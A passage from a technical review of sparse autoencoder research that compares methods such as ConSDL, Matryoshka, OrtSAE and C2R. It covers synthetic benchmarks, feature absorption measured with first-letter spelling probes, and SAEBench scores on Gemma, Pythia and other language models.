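| TopK, 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
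| TopK, 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The search removed most of the remaining error when the dictionary was nearly right but did not help when the dictionary was wrong. Even then, it raised the explained variance of TopK with 9,216 features from 40% to 43%.

### ConSDL: searching for codes throughout training

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which *Beyond SAEs* introduced in October 2026, has no encoder. It searches for the code of every activation during training as well as afterwards. Each training step has three parts:

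1. With the dictionary fixed, 30 rounds of a standard optimization method look for the non-negative code with the lowest L1-penalised loss.
2. The method keeps the latents that came out non-zero and adjusts their strengths without the L1 penalty, which corrects shrinkage.
3. With the codes fixed, it updates the dictionary to improve the reconstruction. An extra penalty applies when two latents that are active on the same input point in very similar directions.

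The synthetic tests used 768 dimensions, between 3,072 and 12,288 features, and four distributions of firing rates, from equal to highly uneven. About 60 features were active per input, and each method had as many latents as there were features. The study matched latents to features by direction and used the same matching to compute code MCC, so a latent could score well only if its direction and its activity corresponded to the same feature. The table gives code MCC in the four most extreme of the 16 settings:

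| | 3,072 features, equal rates | 3,072 features, most uneven rates | 12,288 features, equal rates | 12,288 features, most uneven rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-penalised ReLU | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| TopK | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Across all 16 settings, ConSDL's code MCC was between 0.90 and 1.00, and its dictionary recovery was between 0.92 and 1.00. The SAEs did well only when there were few features and they occurred at fairly even rates, which may explain why earlier synthetic studies disagreed about whether SAEs work. TopK recovered 99.9% of equally frequent features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment but failed with 12,288 of them here, so its strict limit on the number of active latents per input does not guarantee recovery. The two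 experiments differ in dimensions, sparsity and possibly the amount of training.

ConSDL's success is the best evidence so far that a stronger way of computing codes can help an SAE-like method learn the right dictionary. But searching for every code is not enough by itself. *Beyond SAEs* reports that DL-FISTA, an earlier method without an encoder, recovered less of the dictionary as the number of latents grew. When ConSDL was trained on activations from the language model Pythia-160M with the search alone, 9,767 of 12,288 latents never fired. Adding the strength correction fixed this but left about 3,200 near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty then removed.

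ConSDL also had false firings that the high correlations don't reflect. With the most uneven rates, its L0 was between 103 and 128, although at most 60 features were active on average, so at least 40% of its firings must have been wrong. These were probably weak, since code MCC remained high, but F1 would count each one as a full error. The synthetic data contained no parent and child features, so the experiment did not test whether ConSDL avoids absorption.

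The synthetic tests partly supported using agreement between training runs as a substitute for the ground truth. Across methods and settings, agreement on codes correlated at 0.99 with true code recovery, and agreement on directions correlated at 0.90 with dictionary recovery. Matching pursuit was a notable exception. With 9,216 features and the most uneven rates, its runs had an average cosine of 0.61 with each other but only 0.19 with the true dictionary.

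On four real vision and language models, ConSDL's average agreement between runs was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for codes, compared with 0.82 and 0.69 for the best existing designs. Its advantage mostly disappeared in probing tests on the two language models. When probes used a single latent, it tied for the best score on Pythia-160M and came within 0.01 of the best on GPT-2 Small. Either its better recovery does not carry over to real activations, or these probing tasks are not sensitive to it. ConSDL also takes more compute to train than the SAEs, and the study did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

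### How far synthetic results apply to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its synthetic activations are constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, so non-linear features cannot explain an SAE's failure on them. If an SAE design fails on this benchmark, they see little hope that it will succeed on a language model.

The argument is strong for the assumption of linear features, but other assumptions can make synthetic data harder than real data. In the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues, the average feature has an absolute cosine of about 0.37 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even 0.15 is roughly what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because their synthetic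 features were independent. That is plausible for correlation, but features in a language model with thousands of dimensions may overlap much less. Their experiment shows that high explained variance can occur without recovery, but not how often this happens in practice.

Changing how the synthetic data is generated can also reverse which method recovers the features better. Xiao and Wilson generated data from 16 sparse features in 8 dimensions and prepared two versions with the same information, one of which stretched some axes up to 100 times more than others. When the features were random directions in the unstretched space, SAEs trained on the unstretched version had an average cosine of 0.84 with the true directions, against 0.50 for SAEs trained on the stretched version. When the features were random directions in the stretched space, the averages were 0.84 for SAEs trained on the stretched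 version and 0.48 for those trained on the unstretched version. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real network, so the experiment doesn't show how to prepare real activations.

Real activations can also have properties that a generator leaves out. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) found that the same SAE settings left almost no latents permanently inactive on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. A large constant offset in AlphaFold3's activations kept many latents inactive whatever the input. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of latents that were inactive at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. SynthSAEBench adds an offset of length 0.5 to activations with an average length of 28, so it barely tests for this problem.

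SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs' good probing results despite poor reconstruction and the advantage of supervised probes over SAEs. These similarities make it more credible for comparing SAE designs, but different causes could produce the same pattern. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how they are correlated or how much they overlap, and that some concepts may not be single directions. A high recovery score on synthetic data cannot resolve these unknowns, because the experimenter sets these properties when generating the data.

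## Measuring absorption with first-letter labels

Absorption is easy to detect in a toy model because the experimenter knows exactly when the parent feature is present. Researchers don't have such exact labels for most concepts in a language model. If a latent for sarcasm does not activate on a sentence, it may have missed a case, or the sentence may not be sarcastic. A token's first letter is known with certainty, so every S word on which an "S" latent does not activate is a definite miss, and researchers can count the misses across the whole vocabulary. Each letter also covers many words, any of which could have its own latent that absorbs the first-letter feature.

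Chanin and colleagues based the original absorption metric on the first-letter task. Karvonen and colleagues kept the task but changed the metric when they added absorption to SAEBench.

### The spelling task

Chanin and colleagues used tokens that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. They placed each token in a prompt that began with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and left the last answer blank. The prompt makes the model use its knowledge of spelling, so they could test whether a latent affects the answer. Gemma-2-2b did well on this task for both short and long tokens.

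The activations came from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model reads from and adds to, at the token's own position. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% for testing. The weights of the S probe also give a direction for "starts with S", which the researchers could compare with the latents' directions.

Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. To check other models, Chanin and colleagues trained L1-penalised SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and some TopK SAEs on Llama.

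The latent chosen for each letter was the one whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. One latent, or at most a few, clearly stood out for each letter. Choosing the latent by k-sparse probing with $k = 1$ gave nearly identical results, so the findings don't seem to depend on the selection method.

No SAE's latents matched the probes' average F1. As L0 rose, precision fell and recall rose, as in the synthetic experiments. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. However, the best L0 differed between letters, and F1 for rare letters such as Z was highest at the lowest L0. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a single best L0 from the averages.

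Any detector that fires more readily will catch more cases and raise more false alarms, so a trade-off between precision and recall is not evidence of absorption. To show absorption, the researchers had to look at individual misses.

### The case of "short"

In a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, and its decoder direction is clearly aligned with the S probe. But it does not fire on the token "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it.

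On "short", latent 6510 is silent and latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 (presumably as measured on other S words). Latent 1085 therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction on "short" as latent 6510 adds on other S words.

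To find out whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues ablated one latent at a time by setting it to zero. They measured the effect on the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the answer. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5.

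They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the experiment. The latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the small S component, not on the rest of the latent's direction.

The failure shows up only in a list of S words on which latent 6510 is silent, and making that list requires labels.

### Counting split latents first

An SAE can have more than one legitimate latent for a letter, such as one for capital L and another for lowercase L. An absorption metric that treated only the lowercase latent as the "L" latent would count every capital L as a miss.

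Chanin and colleagues therefore look for splits first, using k-sparse probing. They increase $k$ by one at a time and count a new latent as part of the split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent helped much, so it had a single main latent. Splitting was more common in SAEs with a low L0.

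The 0.03 threshold partly separates splitting from absorption by size. Suppose a letter's main latent has perfect precision and 80% recall. Adding a latent that covers another 5% of the letter's tokens raises F1 from 0.889 to 0.919, which just passes the threshold. A latent that covers only 4% more raises F1 to 0.913, too small an increase to pass, so the metric can count that latent as absorbing the letter. This seems reasonable for a practical test, because a user can keep track of two or three large latents but not dozens of small ones. Chanin and colleagues say that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

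### The original absorption rate

The metric of Chanin and colleagues has five steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the splitting test.
2. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each latent. The researchers used integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids running the model separately for every latent.
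4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
5. Divide the count by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{probe's true positives}}$$

For example, suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of the misses pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is then 6%, although absorption explains 40% of the misses. A low rate therefore doesn't mean absorption is a minor cause of low recall.

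Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the ones they trained on Qwen and Llama. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with a lower L0. Both results fit the explanation from toy models. A wider SAE has room for latents that track individual words, and training for a lower L0 more strongly favors having fewer latents fire. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers.

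The metric cannot detect absorption in the later layers of Gemma-2-2b. At around layer 18, attention moves the first-letter information from the token to the position where the model gives its answer. Ablating a latent at the original token has little effect after that, so the researchers used the metric only on layers 0 to 17. They believe that absorption continues in later layers.

The metric also misses two kinds of absorption at any layer. It doesn't count cases where two latents share the letter's direction equally, because neither has a clear lead. It also leaves out any token on which the main latent fires even weakly, and so misses the partial absorption seen in toy models. Chanin and colleagues therefore think the rate is probably an underestimate.

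They set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they judge that any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0, would work about as well. They also tried using the highest score among the wrong letters instead of the average. On the first four layers, this gave slightly higher rates and curves of nearly the same shape.

### The projection score in SAEBench

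An ablation-based metric is slow and does not work in late layers, so SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes to the activation's component along the probe direction. The December 2024 test version, described by Karvonen and colleagues, counted absorption only when a single other latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and supplied at least 40% of that component. When they inspected cases by hand, they found that this version missed many of them. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption were partial, involved several absorbing latents, or both.

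The current version allows for both patterns. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, with length 1. If latent $i$ fires with strength $z_i$ and has the unit-length direction $d_i$, its contribution along the probe direction is:

$$c_i = z_i\, d_i^{\top} p$$

A token can have a non-zero score only if it meets three conditions. The probe must classify it correctly. The main latents must supply less of the probe direction than the activation $x$ contains:

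$$\sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} c_i < x^{\top} p$$

And the absorbing latents must supply at least a share $\tau_{\text{pa}}$ of it:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} c_i}{x^{\top} p} \ge \tau_{\text{pa}}$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}$ contains the main latents from the splitting test. $S_{\text{abs}}$ contains the other latents with the largest positive contributions, up to a maximum of $A_{\max}$, provided that their cosine similarity with the probe is at least $\tau_{\text{ps}}$. The token's score is then:

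$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} c_i}{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} c_i + \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} c_i}$$

All other tokens score 0. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports 1 minus this average, so a higher SAEBench score is better.

The published settings from Karvonen and colleagues are $\tau_{\text{pa}} = 0$, $\tau_{\text{ps}} = -1$ and $A_{\max}$ equal to the total number of latents. These values effectively switch off the filters, so any other latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small the contribution.

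### One token under both metrics

The token "short" passes every test in the original metric, so it adds one to the count. Latent 6510 does not activate, the probe classifies the token correctly, and latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe and an ablation effect more than 5 above the next latent's.

For the SAEBench score, suppose latent 6510 normally fires at a strength of 10, in arbitrary units. Its cosine similarity with the probe is about 0.6, so it normally contributes 6. On "short", it contributes 0, while latent 1085 fires at 50 and contributes 50 × 0.12 = 6. If no other latent contributes, the score is 6/(6 + 0) = 1.

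The two metrics agree on this token but can disagree on others. The table below adds four invented tokens whose activations also have a component of 6 along the probe direction:

| Token | Main latent's contribution | Other latents' contributions | Original metric | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 0 | 6 from one latent | 1 | 1 |
| Two equal absorbers | 0 | 3 from each of two latents | 0 | 1 |
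| Partial absorption | 1.2 | 4.8 from one latent | 0 | 0.8 |
| No absorption | 5.4 | Several small ones: +1.2 and −0.6 in total | 0 | 0.18 |
| Letter lost | 0 | Several small ones: +0.1 and −0.1 in total | 0 | 1 |

The second and third tokens show why Karvonen and colleagues changed the metric. SAEBench gives both a high score, while the original metric misses them. (It gives the second token 0 because two latents with equal contributions would probably have similar ablation effects.)

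The fourth and fifth tokens show the drawbacks of the change. On the fourth, the main latent supplies nearly all of the first-letter signal, but the score is 0.18 because the formula counts a few small positive contributions and ignores the negative ones that partly cancel them. On the fifth, the SAE fails to reconstruct the letter at all, but the score is still the maximum because the formula compares the absorbing latents with the main latents and not with the activation. Setting $\tau_{\text{pa}}$ to 0.4, the share required in the test version, would reduce both scores to 0 and leave the first three unchanged.

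*AdaptiveK* (2025) reports the mean absorption fraction and a stricter measure, the full absorption rate, which is the share of tokens that meet the conditions for complete absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also reports both, and averages only over letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6. This restriction makes sense because a poor probe gives unreliable labels and an unreliable direction.

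Karvonen and colleagues used a different metric and also found that absorption generally increased with width and decreased as L0 rose. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption kept increasing with width up to a million latents. Because these trends appear under such different metrics, they are more credible than any individual score.

Comparisons between SAEs also need matched training. In Karvonen and colleagues' first release, L1-penalised ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption, but after they improved the training method, the same design had the most. They believe many latents in the first set never fired, which presumably left fewer that could absorb anything. They also report that absorption increases with training time. This weakens the claim in *AdaptiveK* that its design greatly reduces absorption, because the competing SAEs were trained on 2,000 times as much data.

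### Why low recall is not enough

Recall is easier to compute than either absorption metric, and absorption always lowers it when the main latent is fully silent. But a latent can have low recall for several other reasons, and they call for different remedies:

| Cause of a miss | What happens on the missed token | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Another main latent fires, such as the one for capital L | Using the latents together |
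| Hedging | The latent has mixed in another feature and fits the token poorly | A wider SAE |
| High threshold or low L0 | The latent's encoder output is positive but too small | A lower threshold or a higher L0 |
| Weak encoding | The activation contains little of the letter's direction | Nothing in the SAE |
| Absorption | A more specific latent supplies the letter's direction | A narrower SAE, a higher L0 or a different training loss |

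Widening the SAE reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, so a researcher who saw only low recall could easily make the problem worse by widening it. To tell hedging from absorption, the researcher has to check whether another latent supplies the missing direction on the tokens that the first latent missed.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* provides direct evidence that the distinction matters, from tests of 36 TopK and ReLU SAEs on first letters in Gemma. The share of a letter's tokens that the main latent missed correlated with the absorption rate at only 0.15. The correlation rose to 0.95 when the paper counted only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired. (A latent counted as associated if the tokens it fired on began with the letter at least five times as often as tokens in general.) Most of the gap between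 the two correlations came from ReLU SAEs with a low L0, which had no latent for the letter and so missed many tokens without absorbing them.

Overall, absorption explained only 19% of the misses by the latent that best covered each letter. In TopK SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of up to 80, it explained 50–71% of these misses. Recall could therefore track absorption fairly well within one family of SAEs but poorly across designs.

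The paper also examined why parent latents in TopK SAEs stay inactive when a more specific latent fires. Allowing slightly more active latents per token would not have activated the parent, even though its encoder output was still positive on 85–96% of these tokens with 20 active latents. With 80 or more active latents, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

### Whether the letter is the model's own feature

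Researchers chose first letters as labels because they are easy to check, not because of evidence that the model uses exactly these 26 concepts. If the model uses slightly different concepts, an SAE could represent them perfectly and still appear to fail.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* looked in each of its 36 SAEs for a latent that covered each letter, which gave 936 pairs of letter and latent. Only 5% of the pairs were a close match. In 55% of them, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens (a median of 97%), but its total was 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The extra tokens often had the letter in second place, and the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The paper concludes that these latents represent something like "the letter near the start".

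The mismatch affects precision more than it affects absorption. A word that starts with S also has an S near its start, so a latent that doesn't fire on that word has missed it under either description. Both absorption metrics use only tokens that start with the letter, so extra firings on other tokens don't worsen the SAE's scores.

The label can also fit poorly because the model itself represents some words differently. The latent for M tended to miss Indonesian verbs with prefixes such as "men-", and the latent for B missed verbs that begin with "ber-". The model encodes the first letter of these verbs weakly. Even among the verbs that the probe classified correctly and the main latent missed, absorption explained only 6 of 243 cases for M and 1 of 84 for B. A recall score would have counted all of these misses against the SAE.

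A more serious problem is that the probe's direction may not be a feature either. In one TopK SAE, latent 3477 is the main latent for S, with a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. It misses 682 test tokens, and the paper counts 486 of them as absorbed. Latent 2108, which detects the letters "st" and fires on tokens such as "stasis" and "stereotyp", absorbs 306 of those. Its cosine similarity with the S probe is 0.476, far higher than the 0.12 in the case of "short".

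The similarity may be this high because training moved the S direction into the "st" latent, as the theory of absorption predicts. Or the probe may have learned to use "st" as evidence for S, because a linear classifier uses any direction that helps it predict the label. In that case, the latent could contain only the model's own "st" direction. The same doubt applies to "short", since the model's direction for the word may always have contained some information about its spelling. The ablation experiment shows that the model uses this component, but it doesn't show that the SAE put it there.

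Experiments on toy models can distinguish these explanations because the experimenter knows the true directions. In language models those directions are unknown, so the evidence for the symptom is stronger than the evidence for its cause. A latent that appears to detect words starting with S does not activate on many of them, and other latents supply the information that the model uses to spell at least some of those it misses. The latent is therefore an unreliable detector, whichever explanation is right.

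It is also unclear how well first letters represent other concepts, because a word's spelling has little to do with its meaning, while a parent such as "fruit" is closely related to its children. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to families of concepts. Zhang and colleagues, who define absorption differently, used families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They first scored which latent won on each example, but the result depended mostly on the number of children in a family, so they switched to comparing directions for whole families. Scores are therefore hard to compare between families of different sizes, which is less of a problem for 26 letters on the same vocabulary.

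### Absorption as an efficient code

Absorption can also look like a sensible way to save space. If a latent identifies the word "short", that already implies the word starts with S, so a second latent for the first letter would be redundant. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use absorption to discover hierarchies in a model.

This defence is good if the purpose is compression, but weaker if someone wants to use the latent as a detector, because they would need a complete list of its exceptions. In one TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found about 79 absorbing latents per letter. The top 26 accounted for only half of the absorbed tokens. Many were latents for a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor".

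Even a complete list of absorbing latents would not restore a clean detector, because about half of the tokens on which these latents fire do not start with the letter. For latent 2108, 44% do not, including "isStatic" and "RestController". Adding it to the S detector would recover 306 missed tokens but also add many false positives. Since absorbing latents often fire without the letter, they are not strictly its children. They are closer to the child features in the toy experiments where the child sometimes occurred alone.

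The paper also reports that none of 7,067 absorbing latents fired only on tokens where its parent latent also fired. This result is less informative than it sounds, because an absorbing latent must by definition fire on some tokens where its parent does not.

Grandien and colleagues argue that a useful hierarchy requires the parent latent to be active whenever the child is. If a latent for "tennis racket" fires on an image, the latent for "tennis" should fire too. They measure hard absorption by how often the parent fires when the child does. For soft absorption, they measure whether the parent fires more strongly as its strongest active child does. These scores don't require labelled concepts, but they need a list of which latents are parents and children.

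Some designs build this requirement into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each child latent to a parent and allows it to fire only when the parent does. But the paper also shows that firing together is not enough to establish that one latent is the parent of another. One latent had no clear meaning but fired on about 20% of tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. Another responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly on political words, so it appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat".

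Cao and colleagues therefore also train a probe for the child concept and require both latents' decoder directions to be among the five that best match the probe. Without this requirement, an SAE could avoid every miss by keeping a meaningless parent latent always active.

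## Reconstruction against labelled-concept scores in language models

Karvonen and colleagues computed the SAEBench absorption score and seven other scores for the same large collection of SAEs. In their results, the SAEs that best reconstruct a language model's activations often do not score best on labelled concepts. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which reconstructs slightly worse than the main alternatives but has far less absorption.

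### Seven designs and eight scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the data cannot explain differences in the scores.

The seven designs were L1-penalised ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and p-annealing SAEs. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires and how strongly it fires in separate steps. P-annealing gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it more closely approximates the number of active latents.

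Besides loss recovered, sparse probing and absorption, the benchmark has five scores:

- Automated interpretability tests whether a language model can describe a latent and then use the description to predict which new texts activate it.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it also relies on gender. The researchers set the latents most related to gender to zero and measure how much the classifier improves on balanced data.
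- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the latents for one class to zero and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse.
- RAVEL swaps latent values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while preserving others, such as the language spoken there.
- Unlearning forces selected latents to negative values to remove dangerous knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.

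The best design depended on the score. These are the results for the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

| Score | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK, then TopK | L1-penalised ReLU |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | L1-penalised ReLU |
| SCR | Matryoshka | L1-penalised ReLU |
| Sparse probing with one latent | L1-penalised ReLU, L0 above 200 | Little difference between designs |

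Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered at low L0. The order of p-annealing and Gated SAEs also differed between the metrics, with p-annealing better on absorption and Gated better on loss recovered. At L0 values between 100 and 500, loss recovered was nearly the same for all designs except p-annealing and L1-penalised ReLU, which scored lower.

The L1-penalised design came last on three of these scores but had the best probing results. The probing scores fell within a narrow range, so this difference may mean little. The probing test also averages each latent over all the tokens of a text (up to 128) before training the classifier. This kind of sparse probing is therefore a poor way to detect absorption, because a latent that fails to fire on some tokens can still indicate that a biography describes a nurse by firing on others.

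No L0 was best for every score. A higher L0 improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduced absorption, while a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also advise against combining the eight scores into one, since the weights would be arbitrary.

### What Matryoshka SAEs gain and lose

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compared their design with the SAEBench collection, using the same data and training settings. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents in five nested prefixes. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

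| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |

A researcher who looked only at explained variance would choose BatchTopK, even though it has about ten times as much absorption as Matryoshka. At higher L0 values, Matryoshka reconstructions gave about the same cross-entropy as BatchTopK ones, despite their lower explained variance. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents capture more of what the model uses. The result at least shows that explained variance and cross-entropy can give different estimates of how much worse a reconstruction is.

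Training a Matryoshka autoencoder with five prefixes took about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka was often no longer the best design when the codes were less sparse, with an L0 above 200.

Width matters even more. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design, but absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. In an update to the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues say that Matryoshka's advantages are clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or disappear in smaller SAEs. The best width for an ordinary SAE therefore depends on whether reconstruction or absorption is the priority.

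### Why nested training reduces absorption

The parent and child example from the earlier proof shows how the nested losses work. Suppose the first prefix contains only the parent latent and the second contains both latents. Under absorption of degree $\delta$, the parent latent outputs $1-\delta$ when both features are present, and the child latent supplies the rest. The full reconstruction is still perfect. But the first prefix must reconstruct the activation without the child latent, and its error on these inputs is:

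$$\lVert (d_1 + d_2) - (1-\delta)d_1 \rVert^2 = 1 + \delta^2$$

The 1 is the error from the child feature, which the first prefix cannot represent. The $\delta^2$ is the error that absorption adds. An ordinary SAE has no such term in its loss, so even a tiny sparsity penalty pushes it to $\delta = 1$.

With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the full code, the part of the total loss that depends on $\delta$ is:

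$$p_{11}(\delta^2 - \lambda\delta)$$

Here $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present. The minimum is at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the child latent would absorb only 5% of the parent's direction. Nested training therefore greatly reduces absorption in this example but does not remove it.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions. When child latents fired, their parent latents stopped firing in an ordinary SAE but kept firing in a Matryoshka SAE, whose directions closely matched the true ones.

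Absorption can arise in more ways in real SAEs than in the example. If the parent and child latents are both in the first prefix, every loss that includes one also includes the other, so nothing penalises absorption between them. The first prefix of the Gemma SAEs had 2,048 latents, enough for many such pairs. A BatchTopK budget can also encourage absorption across prefixes, because absorbing the parent frees a latent. If that latent can reconstruct something stronger than the parent, the total loss may still fall.

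Experiments with the number of prefixes support this account. Using three prefixes instead of five increased absorption but improved loss recovered. Using ten slightly reduced absorption but significantly worsened loss recovered and automated interpretability. When Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the full SAE's loss, cross-entropy matched BatchTopK's, but absorption and SCR got worse. The design can therefore be tuned to trade reconstruction against absorption, and the published version is one such tuning.

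Nested training also brings back some hedging, because a narrow prefix reconstructs better when it mixes correlated features. In the earlier example, where the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, the best single latent tilts 13 degrees towards the child. Adding a second prefix with both latents, without biases or a sparsity penalty, reduces the optimal tilt to about 7 degrees. The parent latent would then fire whenever the parent is present, but its direction would still be slightly wrong.

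*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested losses do not guarantee that different training runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, learn the same general latents.

### Penalising similar directions

Other designs try to reduce absorption without giving up reconstruction. Full absorption gives the child latent a direction halfway between the parent and the child, so OrtSAE, introduced in 2025, penalises latents whose decoder directions are too similar. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that also depends on how strongly the latents fire.

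For each latent $i$, C2R finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction. It then adds a penalty proportional to:

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s values over a batch of inputs, and $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

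Suppose that in a batch of 100 inputs, the parent occurs alone on 20 and with the child on 5, always at strength 1. An SAE with full absorption uses a child latent of strength $\sqrt{2}$:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| Squared cosine | 0 | 0.5 |
| Product used by C2R | 0 | 3.8 |

The L1 penalty encourages absorption, while the C2R penalty discourages it. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of norms falls as absorption increases up to a threshold, which is one third in this example, and rises after that. They found that 88% of the absorbing pairs in their trained SAEs met the condition for the sum to rise.

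The squared cosine seems to do most of the work here, since it makes the penalty zero for the correct solution whatever the norms are. This may be why C2R and OrtSAE perform so similarly. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 and scored them with the SAEBench code. The KL score resembles loss recovered but measures how well the model preserves its whole distribution of predictions, with 1 as a perfect score. The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs:

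| | KL score, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | KL score, Llama-3-8B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | Absorption, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.191 | 0.986 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.036 | 0.985 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.082 | 0.986 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.066 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.002 |

On Gemma, C2R had about a third of BatchTopK's absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Jin and colleagues write that C2R consistently had the lowest absorption in these runs, but in their figures Matryoshka's rate is lower. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. Matryoshka also lost little reconstruction quality, and at a later layer of Gemma its KL score was slightly higher than BatchTopK's, 0.973 against 0.971.

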